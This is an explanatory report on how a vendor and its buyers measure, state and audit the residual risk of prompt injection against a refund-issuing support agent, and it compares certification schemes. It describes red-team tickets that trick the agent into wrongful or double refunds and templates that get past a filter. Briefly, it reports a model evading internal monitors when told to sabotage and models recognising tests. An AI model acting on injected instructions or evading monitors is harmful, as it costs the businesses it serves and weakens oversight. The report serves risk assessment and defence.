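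Even for attacks nobody has thought of, the vendor can calculate how much damage the agent could do if an attack worked every time. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, suggests suitable measures, including the largest value and speed of transactions within an agent's authority and the time people need to detect and reverse a mistake. Suppose the support agent can issue 30 refunds an hour and the shop checks its ledger once a day. An attack that always worked could then take 720 refunds of $200, or $144,000, before anyone noticed. If ordinary code limits the agent to $1,000 of refunds a day, the possible loss falls to $1,000. Neither figure depends on how well anyone tested the model, although someone still has to check that the limit works.

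### Accepting a risk

Risk acceptance is a named person's decision to keep running a system despite a weakness that could in principle be removed or avoided. The record should give the reasons, the compensating controls that limit harm in the meantime, and the date the acceptance ends. AIUC makes similar recommendations for financial firms with high-risk AI systems, including an accountable decision-maker, conditions of approval and expiry dates for exceptions.

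On 30 April the vendor's chief operating officer accepts the remaining risk from finding B, the double refunds, because the lasting fix can't ship before the summer and switching refunds off would remove a feature customers have paid for. To contain the harm, the vendor keeps the $200 limit and adds a daily alert that lists every order with more than one refund. Her acceptance ends on 31 August 2026, or sooner if the supplier replaces the model or the agent gains a new permission.

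A temporary acceptance of risk tends to become permanent if it has no end date, because nobody has a reason to review it. When this acceptance expires, the finding reopens unless the person who signed it signs again on the basis of a new test. A buyer who sees a third renewal can reasonably conclude that the vendor doesn't plan to fix the weakness.

Before seeing the results, the buyer should also set the highest loss she would accept. Otherwise, almost any result can look tolerable. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about Anthropic's assessment of biological risks from its newest model. The scores had risen without triggering the next threshold, and he wanted to know what score would have triggered it.

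### Who bears the loss

The vendor's chief operating officer can accept the risk to the vendor, but the shop pays for wrongful refunds. The vendor can't accept that loss on the shop's behalf, just as the testers couldn't accept a risk for the vendor. If the contract required the vendor to repay wrongful refunds, she could accept more of the loss.

AIUC applies this principle to an almost identical case, an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The institution using the agent decides whether the risk is within its risk appetite, and neither the assessor nor the tool's supplier can decide for it. AIUC publishes a standard for AI agents and has an interest in more assessments, but this point doesn't depend on anyone using its standard.

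Buyers of the same release can face very different risks. A T-shirt shop may never issue a refund above $40, whereas a jeweller may want the agent to issue refunds of $10,000. A third shop may connect the agent to its full customer database, so a successful attack could expose addresses as well as cost the shop money. The vendor doesn't know these details unless the shops supply them.

| Party | What it controls | What it should pass on |
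|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model's training, its versions and any filters the supplier runs | Attack success rates by number of attempts, with and without safeguards, and notice of model changes |
| Application vendor | The agent's instructions, ticket filter, refund tool and default limits | All four parts of residual risk for the release on sale, and the settings it assumed |
| Buyer | The refund limit, the connected data, staff approval and daily monitoring | Incidents and near misses, reported back to the vendor |

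A safeguard can be missing because none of these parties added it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its own site, claude.ai, where the model receives extra safety instructions, than through the programming interface that vendors pay to use, without those instructions. According to NeuralTrust, Anthropic recommends that developers who use the interface add comparable safeguards. A vendor that quotes the claude.ai result without adding them overstates how well its customers are protected.

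### What NIST and EU law ask for

MANAGE 1.4 in NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework covers residual risk. Organisations following it document "negative residual risks" to both "downstream acquirers" of an AI system and its end users. For the support agent, the shop is the downstream acquirer and its customers are the end users. The framework is voluntary. It also doesn't require vendors to share the documentation with acquirers, so a vendor could satisfy the wording with a file that no acquirer ever sees.

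NIST defines negative residual risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". A vendor that reads this narrowly might leave out findings A and B, since the filter has partly mitigated both. Leaving them out would defeat the purpose of stating residual risk, because the shop still loses money when a mitigated attack succeeds.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to have a risk management process that leaves the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, at a level "judged to be acceptable". In practice the provider makes that judgement, and there is no numerical limit in the article. Article 13 requires providers to give instructions to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The instructions must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable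 circumstances that could change it. They must also describe foreseeable uses and misuses that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The term "residual risk" does not appear in Article 13, and a provider could comply without disclosing individual findings or trial counts.

These articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, with final dates of 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council backed those dates in 2026. The support agent probably falls outside both groups, since Annex III doesn't mention customer refunds, and a shop's lost money isn't the kind of harm Article 9 addresses. A shop can still use Article 13 as a checklist for its contract.

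### Whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection

*When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that prompt injection may never be fully solved at the level of the model. In a December 2025 article, the NCSC contrasted it with SQL injection, an older attack that hides commands in data sent to a database. Engineers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model has no internal boundary between the two. The NCSC advises designers to limit what a successful attack can do, and to reconsider using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

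OpenAI said in the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts that statement with a result from Anthropic. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, which reads and acts on web pages, failed in all 129 test scenarios.

This is real progress, but it doesn't refute the NCSC's or OpenAI's statements, which cover every possible attack. If the 129 scenarios were independent samples of the attacks a buyer will face, the true share that succeed could still be as high as 2.3%. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. A buyer should therefore be suspicious of any statement that lists prompt injection as a removed risk, unless the vendor can point to ordinary code that makes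 the harmful action impossible.

### What developers' figures let a buyer compute

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt injection results by type of task, number of attempts and use of safeguards. VentureBeat contrasts two kinds of task. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

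A buyer can work out from these figures how much persistence helps an attacker and that the safeguards cut the 200-attempt success rate by about a quarter. But the buyer can't safely extrapolate from them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have passed a 78.6% success rate by the eighth attempt instead of needing up to 200. Some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others, so a formula based on the average success rate overstates what persistence achieves.

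The buyer also can't work out how many of the 200 attempts succeeded, because a case with one success counts the same as a case with 150. That number matters a great deal for refunds, where every success costs money, but much less for a leaked customer database, where one leak is enough.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has the opposite limitation. In OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer can calculate that about two in every 1,000 such attacks succeed. But the figure is an average, so it doesn't show how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If the failures all came from a few scenarios in which the attack always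 works, that chance would be 0.21%, however many attempts the attacker made. For jailbreaks, OpenAI does report results by number of attempts, counting the model as successful only if it resists every one.

The average also varies widely between models with similar names. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives resistance rates of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. Attacks therefore succeed about 14 times as often on Sol as on Astra, and about 20 times as often on Luna. Newer models aren't always more resistant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a 2.94% failure rate for the older GPT-5.6 Luna, against 4.20% for GPT-6 Luna, though OpenAI revises its tests over time. If the support agent's vendor says only that it uses "GPT-6", the shop can't tell which of these rates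 applies. TechRepublic also cautions that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in live use.

Google has published less. According to VentureBeat's comparison, which covered Gemini 3, only Anthropic published figures of this kind. For Gemini 4 Argon, a buyer can consult the agent-swarm experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, though it gives no failure rate for a finished product.

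An outside test that several developers use would make comparison easier. Gray Swan has run a large public competition in hiding malicious instructions in material that agents read, and both Anthropic and OpenAI report results from its tests. The company isn't entirely separate from the developers, since employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper describing the competition, along with employees of US and UK government testing bodies (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Even with a shared test, a buyer would have to check that both developers allowed the same number of attempts and used the same safeguards.

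All these models now have successors. Anthropic released a system card for Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A vendor should quote the figures for the version its product runs, even if a newer version's figures look better.

### Statements in words

Developers also describe residual risk without numbers, sometimes more completely than with them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It distinguishes between known misalignment, which Anthropic expects to cause little harm, and undetected misalignment that is severe and pervasive, which Anthropic considers very unlikely. Separate parts cover matters outside the report's scope and its limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This structure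 is close to the four parts above, and a vendor could copy it for a much smaller product.

However, a buyer can't calculate much from "very unlikely". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after a series of incidents. Readers learn that the risk went up, which is useful and to Anthropic's credit, but they can't tell whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold. Mowshowitz, who tentatively agrees that the risk is still "low" for the 5.2 models, calls such assessments by the company "a function of vibes".

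Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it wanted to "be transparent about what risks remain". The system card discloses that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's, and that the model can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's account of its limitations, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A customer can't quantify the risk from either statement, but both identify something the customer's own controls may need to cover.

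### From a success rate to a monthly loss

The shop can turn the support agent's test results into money with a simple formula:

expected monthly loss = malicious tickets per month × success rate × loss per success.

Suppose the shop expects 50 malicious tickets a month, based on past refund fraud, and assumes each success costs the full $200. The April campaign had 3 successes in 200, or 1.5%, so the expected loss is 50 × 0.015 × $200 = $150 a month. The exact 95% interval for the success rate is about 0.3% to 4.3%, which puts the expected loss between about $30 and $430 a month.

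For a jeweller that wants a refund limit of $10,000, the same calculation gives $7,500 a month.

| Assumed success rate | Monthly loss, $200 limit | Monthly loss, $10,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3%, the lower limit | about $30 | about $1,550 |
| 1.5%, the April result | $150 | $7,500 |
| 4.3%, the upper limit | about $430 | about $21,600 |
| 20%, if every attacker uses the best known template | $2,000 | $100,000 |

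The last row lies far outside the interval. One of the April templates worked in two of its ten runs. If someone found a similar wording and posted it online, all 50 tickets might use it, and the loss would be more than four times the interval's upper limit. The interval reflects only the chance variation in a sample of 200 tickets, and it is too narrow even for that because it ignores clustering by template. It also doesn't allow for attackers who choose templates that work better than the testers' average.

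The rows for the jeweller are also less reliable, since nobody has tested the agent with a $10,000 limit. A higher limit would probably attract more attackers, and more patient ones, so the figures of 50 tickets and 1.5% could both be too low.

Despite these weaknesses, the calculation helps with decisions. A loss of $150 a month may be less than the shop would pay staff to review every refund, and staff also approve some refunds they shouldn't. With a loss of $7,500 a month, the jeweller would do better to keep the agent's limit at $200 and have a person approve anything larger.

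### What expected loss leaves out

The average loss doesn't show how much losses vary from month to month. At a 1.5% attack success rate, the jeweller has a 47% chance of losing nothing in a given month, so a first month without losses is poor evidence that the agent is secure. The jeweller also has about a 17% chance of at least two successful attacks in a month, which would cost at least $20,000 if each reached the limit. A small firm may struggle to survive several such months in a row even if it can afford the average loss.

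The formula also treats the number of attacks as fixed, but someone who gets one refund will probably come back and may tell others.

The total excludes untested areas, which amounts to assuming they carry no risk. If an attacker can manipulate the agent through an attachment, the true loss could be many times $150. The total also excludes exposed customer data, staff time spent on disputes, and genuine customers whose tickets the filter blocks.

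The vendor and any insurer may face losses at many shops at the same time, because a template that works at one shop will probably work at every shop on the same release. If the vendor has 300 customers, the expected total is $45,000 a month, but a single shared template could raise it to $600,000. AIUC urges financial firms and their regulators to monitor such common dependencies, including how many institutions use the same model or agent platform.

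### The completed statement

The vendor's statement for release 3.3 puts these pieces together.

| Part | Entry, dated 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| System | Support agent, release 3.3, with the ticket filter on and a $200 refund limit |
| Known weaknesses left open | None |
| Weaknesses reduced but not removed | Finding A, late refunds, medium: 1 success in 200 tickets. Finding B, double refunds, high: 2 in 200. The testers wrote these tickets to beat the filter. A replay of the March templates had 0 successes in 400 |
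| Areas not tested | Attachments, the login page, staff accounts, the refund service's own code, other customers' data, and any refund limit above $200 |
| Allowance for what no test found | About one in ten new templates may work (2 of 20; 95% interval 1% to 32%). An attack that always worked could cost $144,000 before a daily ledger check, or $1,000 if the shop sets a daily limit of that amount |
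| Compensating controls | The $200 limit, enforced in code, and a daily alert for orders with more than one refund |
| Acceptance | The vendor's chief operating officer, for the vendor only, until 31 August 2026 or an earlier change to the model or the agent's permissions |
| Expected loss | $150 a month for a shop that receives 50 malicious tickets, about $430 at the upper statistical limit, and $2,000 if attackers share the best known template |
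| Left to the buyer | The refund limit, any daily limit, which data to connect, when staff must approve a refund, and whether to accept the remaining risk |

The shop fills in the last row itself. Its finance director might accept the risk until the end of August, provided the agent refunds no more than $1,000 a day and has no access to customers' addresses. The jeweller can't sign the same statement with a $10,000 limit, because the vendor lists that limit as untested.

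## Independent audits and certificates

The vendor wrote the residual risk statement for release 3.3 itself, so the shop may want an outsider to check it. Card payments and banking already have rules for turning an attack test into evidence that other organisations accept. Those rules concern conventional computer systems, but they show what a buyer could reasonably ask of an AI certificate.

### Card payments: fix the flaw and test again

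Businesses that store, process or transmit card details must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies such as Visa and Mastercard enforce. Under Requirement 11.4, a business must have a written method for penetration testing and arrange tests from inside and outside its network at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. The testers may be employees if they are independent of the people who run the systems.

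After the test, the business must fix the exploitable weaknesses, in line with its own assessment of the risk, and repeat the penetration test to verify the fixes. It must keep the results of the tests and fixes for at least 12 months. An assessor who finds a report of a serious flaw but no repeat test has a clear reason to record that the business doesn't meet the requirement.

Suppose the support agent's vendor handles card details in its refund service, and a penetration tester gets in with a former employee's password. The vendor disables the account, and the tester tries again and fails. The failed attempt is strong evidence that the fix works, because a disabled account rejects the password every time. A language model can respond differently to the same attack, so a similar rule for AI would have to require repeated runs and some new attacks.

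At a large business, a qualified assessor writes a detailed report on compliance and a shorter attestation, and customers usually receive only the attestation. It shows whether the business meets the requirements but doesn't list what the penetration testers found. Many smaller businesses complete a self-assessment questionnaire instead.

### Banks: an authority confirms the test

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Firms that the authorities select must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, the testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm. TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank and national central banks published in 2018 and later aligned with DORA, sets out the procedure. For a bank, it runs roughly as follows:

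1. A small team inside the bank proposes which critical functions the testers should attack, and the authority approves the scope. The staff who defend the bank's systems don't know about the test.
2. A threat intelligence provider studies who might attack this bank and how, and the testers build their scenarios from that work.
3. The testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks.
4. The testers write a report. The defenders, who now learn of the test, write their own, and both sides replay the attacks together.
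5. The bank gives the authority a summary of the findings and a remediation plan, with the cause of each weakness, the intended fix, who is responsible and when they expect to finish.
6. The authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. Authorities in other EU countries can recognise it, which spares a bank with business in several countries from repeating the test in each.

The attestation confirms only how the bank conducted the test. A bank could receive one even if the attackers reached every target. It could also receive one before finishing its repairs, because at that stage the authority has a plan to review. PCI DSS is stricter about repeating the test, while under DORA the findings go to an outside authority that can demand action. Under both regimes, ordinary customers have to rely on a summary.

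DORA also requires testers to have proven expertise and indemnity insurance, and to either be formally certified or follow a code of conduct. Banks may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must hire external testers for every third test. The largest banks must always use external testers. A technology supplier may also arrange one pooled test for several financial customers, so an AI vendor that sells to banks could face such a test.

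### Six assessments of one AI vendor

No authority approves the scope of a red-team test on a shop's support agent. The shop has to rely on whatever private assessment the vendor has bought, and such assessments differ greatly in what the assessor examines.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, distinguishes between confirmatory and robustness assessments. A confirmatory assessor looks at how the developer tested its system and whether the results support its conclusions. For the support agent, that could mean recounting the 24 successes in the March logs. A robustness assessor applies independent methods, for example by writing new malicious tickets. Most of the documents below report confirmatory assessments, often of a procedure.

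| Assessment | What the assessor examines | Does anyone attack the product? | Does anyone retest fixes? | What the buyer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's letter | One release, within the scope the vendor ordered | Yes | Only if the vendor pays for a retest | A summary, sometimes with counts |
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's controls | The auditor doesn't | The auditor may check that the vendor followed its own rule | Tests of controls and any exceptions, but no attack results |
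| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor's system for managing AI | The auditor doesn't | The auditor follows up faults in the management system | A certificate with a scope |
| HITRUST AI security certificate | Evidence for a list of AI security requirements | The vendor arranges evaluations such as red teaming | The assessor checks the vendor's evidence | A certificate, and scores if the vendor shares the report |
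| STAR listing | Answers to a questionnaire and, at a higher level, an outside certificate | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | A public registry entry |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A named agent and the controls around it | Yes, at least every three months | The vendor must track fixes | A certificate, and an audit report if the vendor shares it |

The tester's letter is the simplest of these documents and the most directly based on the attack. The firm that tested the support agent could write one page naming release 3.3, the attacker it imitated and the dates in April, and stating that 3 attacks succeeded in 200 tickets. No general standard governs such letters, though, so another firm could write "we tested the agent and the vendor addressed our findings" and also call it a letter of attestation. A buyer can ask whether the letter predates the last retest, and whether the firm will confirm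 directly that nobody has altered the text.

### Why a clean SOC 2 report can describe an easily manipulated agent

SOC 2 has a better-defined form. Licensed accountants examine a company's controls under the attestation standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) explains that the controls concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is the only category every report must include. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

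Suppose an accountant examines the support agent's vendor. She picks 25 changes to the agent's instructions and finds an approval for each. She confirms that only four employees can raise the refund limit and that every refund has a log entry. She also checks whether the vendor followed its 30-day rule for high-severity findings, as it did for finding B. She finds no exceptions and issues a clean report.

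That same week, a fraudster could file a ticket using the April template that produced a double refund in two of its ten runs. The ticket would arrive through the proper channel, the agent would use its own account to pay an amount below $200, and the log would record all of it. The shop would lose money even though every control the accountant tested had worked.

The accountant hasn't made a mistake, because her opinion is about whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the vendor would meet the commitments it wrote for its customers. If the vendor never promised that the agent would withstand malicious tickets, she has no such promise to test. If the vendor chose to include processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is accurate and authorised, she would have more reason to look at wrongful refunds. Even then, she would probably examine a sample of past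 refunds rather than try to obtain new ones.

A SOC 2 report is still useful for this agent, because the red team's results would mean very little if anyone at the vendor could quietly remove the $200 limit. The shop should read the accountant's tests and the vendor's description of its system to see whether the controls included red teaming.

### The proposed SOC 2 criteria

The AICPA has proposed criteria that mention some of the missing risks. Its October 2026 exposure draft adds "points of focus" on prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring, AI governance, training data, the disclosure of AI-generated output, and automated decisions. The AICPA's SOC 2 working group is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Umesh writes that, if the AICPA approves them, the criteria will apply to engagements that start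 on or after 31 December 2027, and auditors may adopt them earlier.

Under the current criteria, points of focus help a company and its auditor decide whether controls meet a criterion, but the auditor need not assess each one. If that stays the same, a vendor could respond to the point about prompt manipulation with a ticket filter and a policy for reviewing it. The auditor could then confirm that the filter was on and that the reviews took place, without learning that one in ten new templates gets past the filter.

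The AICPA is also consulting on how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026). That could matter just as much to AI buyers, because a description that named the model version, the agent's tools and their limits would let the shop check whether the report covers the product it is buying.

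### ISO/IEC 42001, HITRUST and STAR

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Organisations can be certified against it, but the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it covers the management system, not the behaviour of any agent. At the support agent's vendor, an auditor would look for an AI risk assessment that covers malicious tickets, someone responsible for the risk, and evidence that managers reviewed it. The vendor also states in writing which of the standard's controls apply to it and why. If the auditor finds a fault, such as a missing review, the vendor has to correct it. A successful attack isn't necessarily a fault in this sense, because a well-managed company can know about a weakness and accept it.

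The certificate does have the advantage that national accreditation bodies supervise the accredited certification bodies that issue it. A certifier that approved everyone could therefore lose its accreditation.

HITRUST, a US organisation that began in health care, covers AI security in more depth. Its AI assessment adds as many as 44 requirements to one of its general security assessments, including evaluations such as red teaming. An outside assessor scores the vendor's evidence, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before it issues a certificate. The vendor therefore has to show that someone tested the system, but the assessor doesn't have to repeat the tests.

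STAR is a public registry of cloud and AI vendors run by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit. At the entry level, a vendor answers the alliance's questionnaire about itself. A higher level for AI also requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A buyer who sees only "STAR" should check the level to find out whether an outsider assessed the vendor.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance is more demanding than an entry-level listing. For companies that build AI applications, the alliance calls for independent assessments at least once a year, by assessors with AI expertise, and for adversarial testing "where applicable". Its separate guidelines for auditors include a check on how the vendor manages audits, including remediation schedules and the review of past reports. An auditor who followed them closely could ask for the March report on the support agent and see that finding B was still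 only "reduced".

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is the only one of the six certification schemes whose own operator attacks the product. AIUC launched it in 2025. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in force, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. At least five are optional, including one on flagging high-risk outputs for human review. Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a vendor "should" have and others that it "may" have.

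The certificate applies to an identified agent, which suits the support agent's buyer better than a certificate for the whole company. But Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so each vendor can choose which product to submit and which tools and data flows to include. AIUC has since proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and told it that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. Its list of what to assess includes model versions, instructions, tools, permissions, financial limits and points where people approve an action. A buyer can compare that list with the scope in the vendor's audit report, since a certificate for an agent with a $200 refund limit is poor evidence for an agent with the jeweller's $10,000 limit.

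Six requirements concern testing by outsiders at least every three months. The tests cover resistance to attack, harmful outputs, off-topic outputs, risks the customer defines, false statements and tool use. The requirement on attacks lists red teaming, prompt injection, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool use as example tests. The tool-use requirement covers unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's scope.

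AIUC illustrates its certification with the example of an unauthorised refund. The vendor supplies the agent's tool-access settings, transaction limits and records of tool calls. Testers then try to get the agent to take unauthorised actions. Human approval for sensitive actions is only a supplemental control, so a certified support agent may be able to pay refunds without it.

Some requirements are tested less directly than others. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. The main control that AIUC lists for misuse in cyberattacks is a set of test results from the developer of the underlying model, so a vendor that uses another company's model can pass on that company's results. This makes sense for a small vendor, but any mistake the supplier made will carry over to every certificate that relies on the same model.

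### Tests, retests and the missing pass mark

The certificate lasts 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a company that sells a customer-support agent. Testing continues every three months during that time. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A January certificate for the support agent would predate the March campaign, the new filter and the April campaign that got past it.

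Published figures for the size of the test are hard to compare. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, puts it at over 5,000 adversarial scenarios in *AIUC-1 Explained* and says AIUC updates the list every quarter. AIUC's July requirements and controls contain no count. Mindgard's figure doesn't show how many scenarios concern refunds, or whether a scenario is one attempt or a template that testers run repeatedly. If 500 independent attempts concerned refunds and all failed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.6% on the attack success rate. With 50 attempts, the bound would be about 6%, and the certificate could look the same in both cases.

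Vendors have to fix the weaknesses that testing reveals before they are certified. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits for AIUC-1, describes this as part of the process. AIUC expects the vendor to give each finding an owner and a deadline based on severity, and to track the fix. But AIUC-1 has no equivalent of the PCI DSS rule that testers must repeat the test to verify each correction. The next quarterly round of testing can verify the fixes if it includes the old attacks and new ones from people who know about the fixes.

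The July requirements and controls also don't set a pass mark, such as a maximum attack success rate. They don't specify the number of attempts per attack or what happens to the certificate if a quarterly test goes badly. Two certified agents might therefore resist attacks at very different rates. AIUC is stricter in its advice to financial firms, recommending that test records state the acceptance criteria. The shop can ask the vendor which criteria its certification used, and whether they were set before anyone saw the results.

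The rule on changes to the agent has a similar weakness. AIUC expects vendors to define which changes need approval, and gives a 10% shift in test performance as one example of a material change. Suppose the share of attacks that succeed against the support agent doubles from 1.5% to 3%, so that the share it resists falls from 98.5% to 97%. A vendor that measured resistance and applied the 10% example literally would find no material change, although the shop's expected losses had doubled.

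According to Fin, the vendor receives a certificate and a comprehensive audit report at the end of the process. The vendor decides whether the customer sees that report. AIUC-1 also has a requirement to limit the public release of technical details that could help attackers, and it lists performance metrics as an example. A vendor can still share results privately with a customer, but it could cite this requirement when it declines to publish its attack success rate. AIUC-1's requirement to maintain a transparency policy is optional.

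### The AICPA's offering with AIUC

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly tests (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

An accountant can check that nobody removed the $200 limit between January and June, and a tester can file tickets to see what the agent does within that limit. A buyer who received both reports would know more than a buyer who received only one, provided that both covered the same release and period.

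The AICPA partnership also makes it easier for buyers to take AIUC-1 seriously, because it lends the scheme some of the standing of an established profession. Zeltser had observed that calling AIUC-1 a "standard" rested on AIUC's own authority, because AIUC accredits the auditors. The AICPA's support isn't the same as accreditation by an independent body, and it doesn't set a pass mark. Desai calls the quarterly work "retesting", but a buyer should ask whether this means attacking last quarter's weaknesses again or running new scenarios.

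### Who chooses the auditor

The vendor commissions all six assessments and usually chooses the assessor. Zeltser objects to this arrangement by comparison with SOC 2, where audit firms compete for repeat business and promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the report's credibility. An AIUC-1 auditor also depends on its clients and could examine evidence less closely to keep one, even if nobody asked it to.

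Speed is a selling point. Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, quotes AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani as saying their partnership makes the process "faster and more efficient". Certification takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. A short audit can still be good, especially if the vendor has kept its records in order, but a buyer comparing two certificates can't tell which audit was more rigorous.

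Outside testers of the largest models rely on companies to give them access voluntarily. One expert told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026), and attributed short testing periods and limited access partly to this dependence. The vendor of the support agent has the same power over its testers, since it can decline to hire them again.

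Changing who pays would remove part of the problem. Several shops could commission a joint test of the support agent and choose the testers themselves, much as DORA lets banks run pooled tests. They would need the vendor's permission and a way to share the cost, which is easier for 20 banks than for 300 small retailers. A cheaper remedy would be for the report to disclose who selected the assessor, how long the assessor has worked for the vendor, and what else the assessor sells to the vendor.

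### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. Separate firms collect the evidence and write the audit reports. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls, while AIUC runs the attack tests. Zeltser reports that another critic, Zack Korman, argues that combining AIUC's roles creates conflicts of interest at every step.

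A company that sells certificates gains from a standard most customers can meet. As the tester, it might hesitate to fail a customer it wants to certify. As the insurer, it gets more business when more agents qualify. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also helps the vendor close gaps in its policies and technical controls before testing the agent. AIUC would then have some reason to find that a control it helped design works.

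AIUC acknowledges a commercial interest in outside assurance. It has also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". This could happen if many vendors used AIUC-1 and its tests all missed the same weakness. Fortune (2025) named Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among AIUC's backers when the company launched publicly with $15 million in funding. Many agents run on Anthropic's models, so AIUC may certify products that depend on a company whose co-founder has invested in AIUC. A buyer would expect to find this investment in a list of the assessor's commercial relationships, although it is not evidence of bias.

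Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. That model contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC will bear the losses if it certifies weak agents. A rating agency doesn't repay investors when a bond it rated highly defaults.

American insurers funded the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because faulty electrical equipment was causing fires they had to pay for, but the laboratory didn't sell the insurance. Having money at stake also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Ambac and MBIA, two US bond insurers, guaranteed mortgage-related securities before 2008 and suffered enormous losses when those securities failed.

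The reply also depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, AIUC earns commission on business that a partner insurer underwrites. If so, the partner bears much of the immediate cost of a bad certificate. AIUC would still suffer if the partner raised its prices or left, but later and less severely than if it paid the claim itself.

Insurance can also fail to cover the losses a particular buyer cares about. Suppose a policy on the support agent pays only for losses above $10,000 a year. The shop's expected loss of $150 a month comes to $1,800 a year, so it would probably never file a claim. A leaked customer database would lead to a claim, so AIUC would have good reason to test for leaks. Claims data from certified agents could show how well this works in practice, though whether certified agents fail less often is a separate question from who has an incentive to be strict.

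### Outside auditors under the White House accord

The largest AI developers are about to hire outside assessors under less detailed rules than banks follow. In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, companies agreed to watch for risks, set up internal safeguards and have outside assessors judge how well the safeguards work. An independent board committee at each company is to oversee the findings and the company's response.

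Desai, who runs Schellman, argues that the accord has a serious gap because it calls for independent assessments without specifying who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope and publish a favourable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

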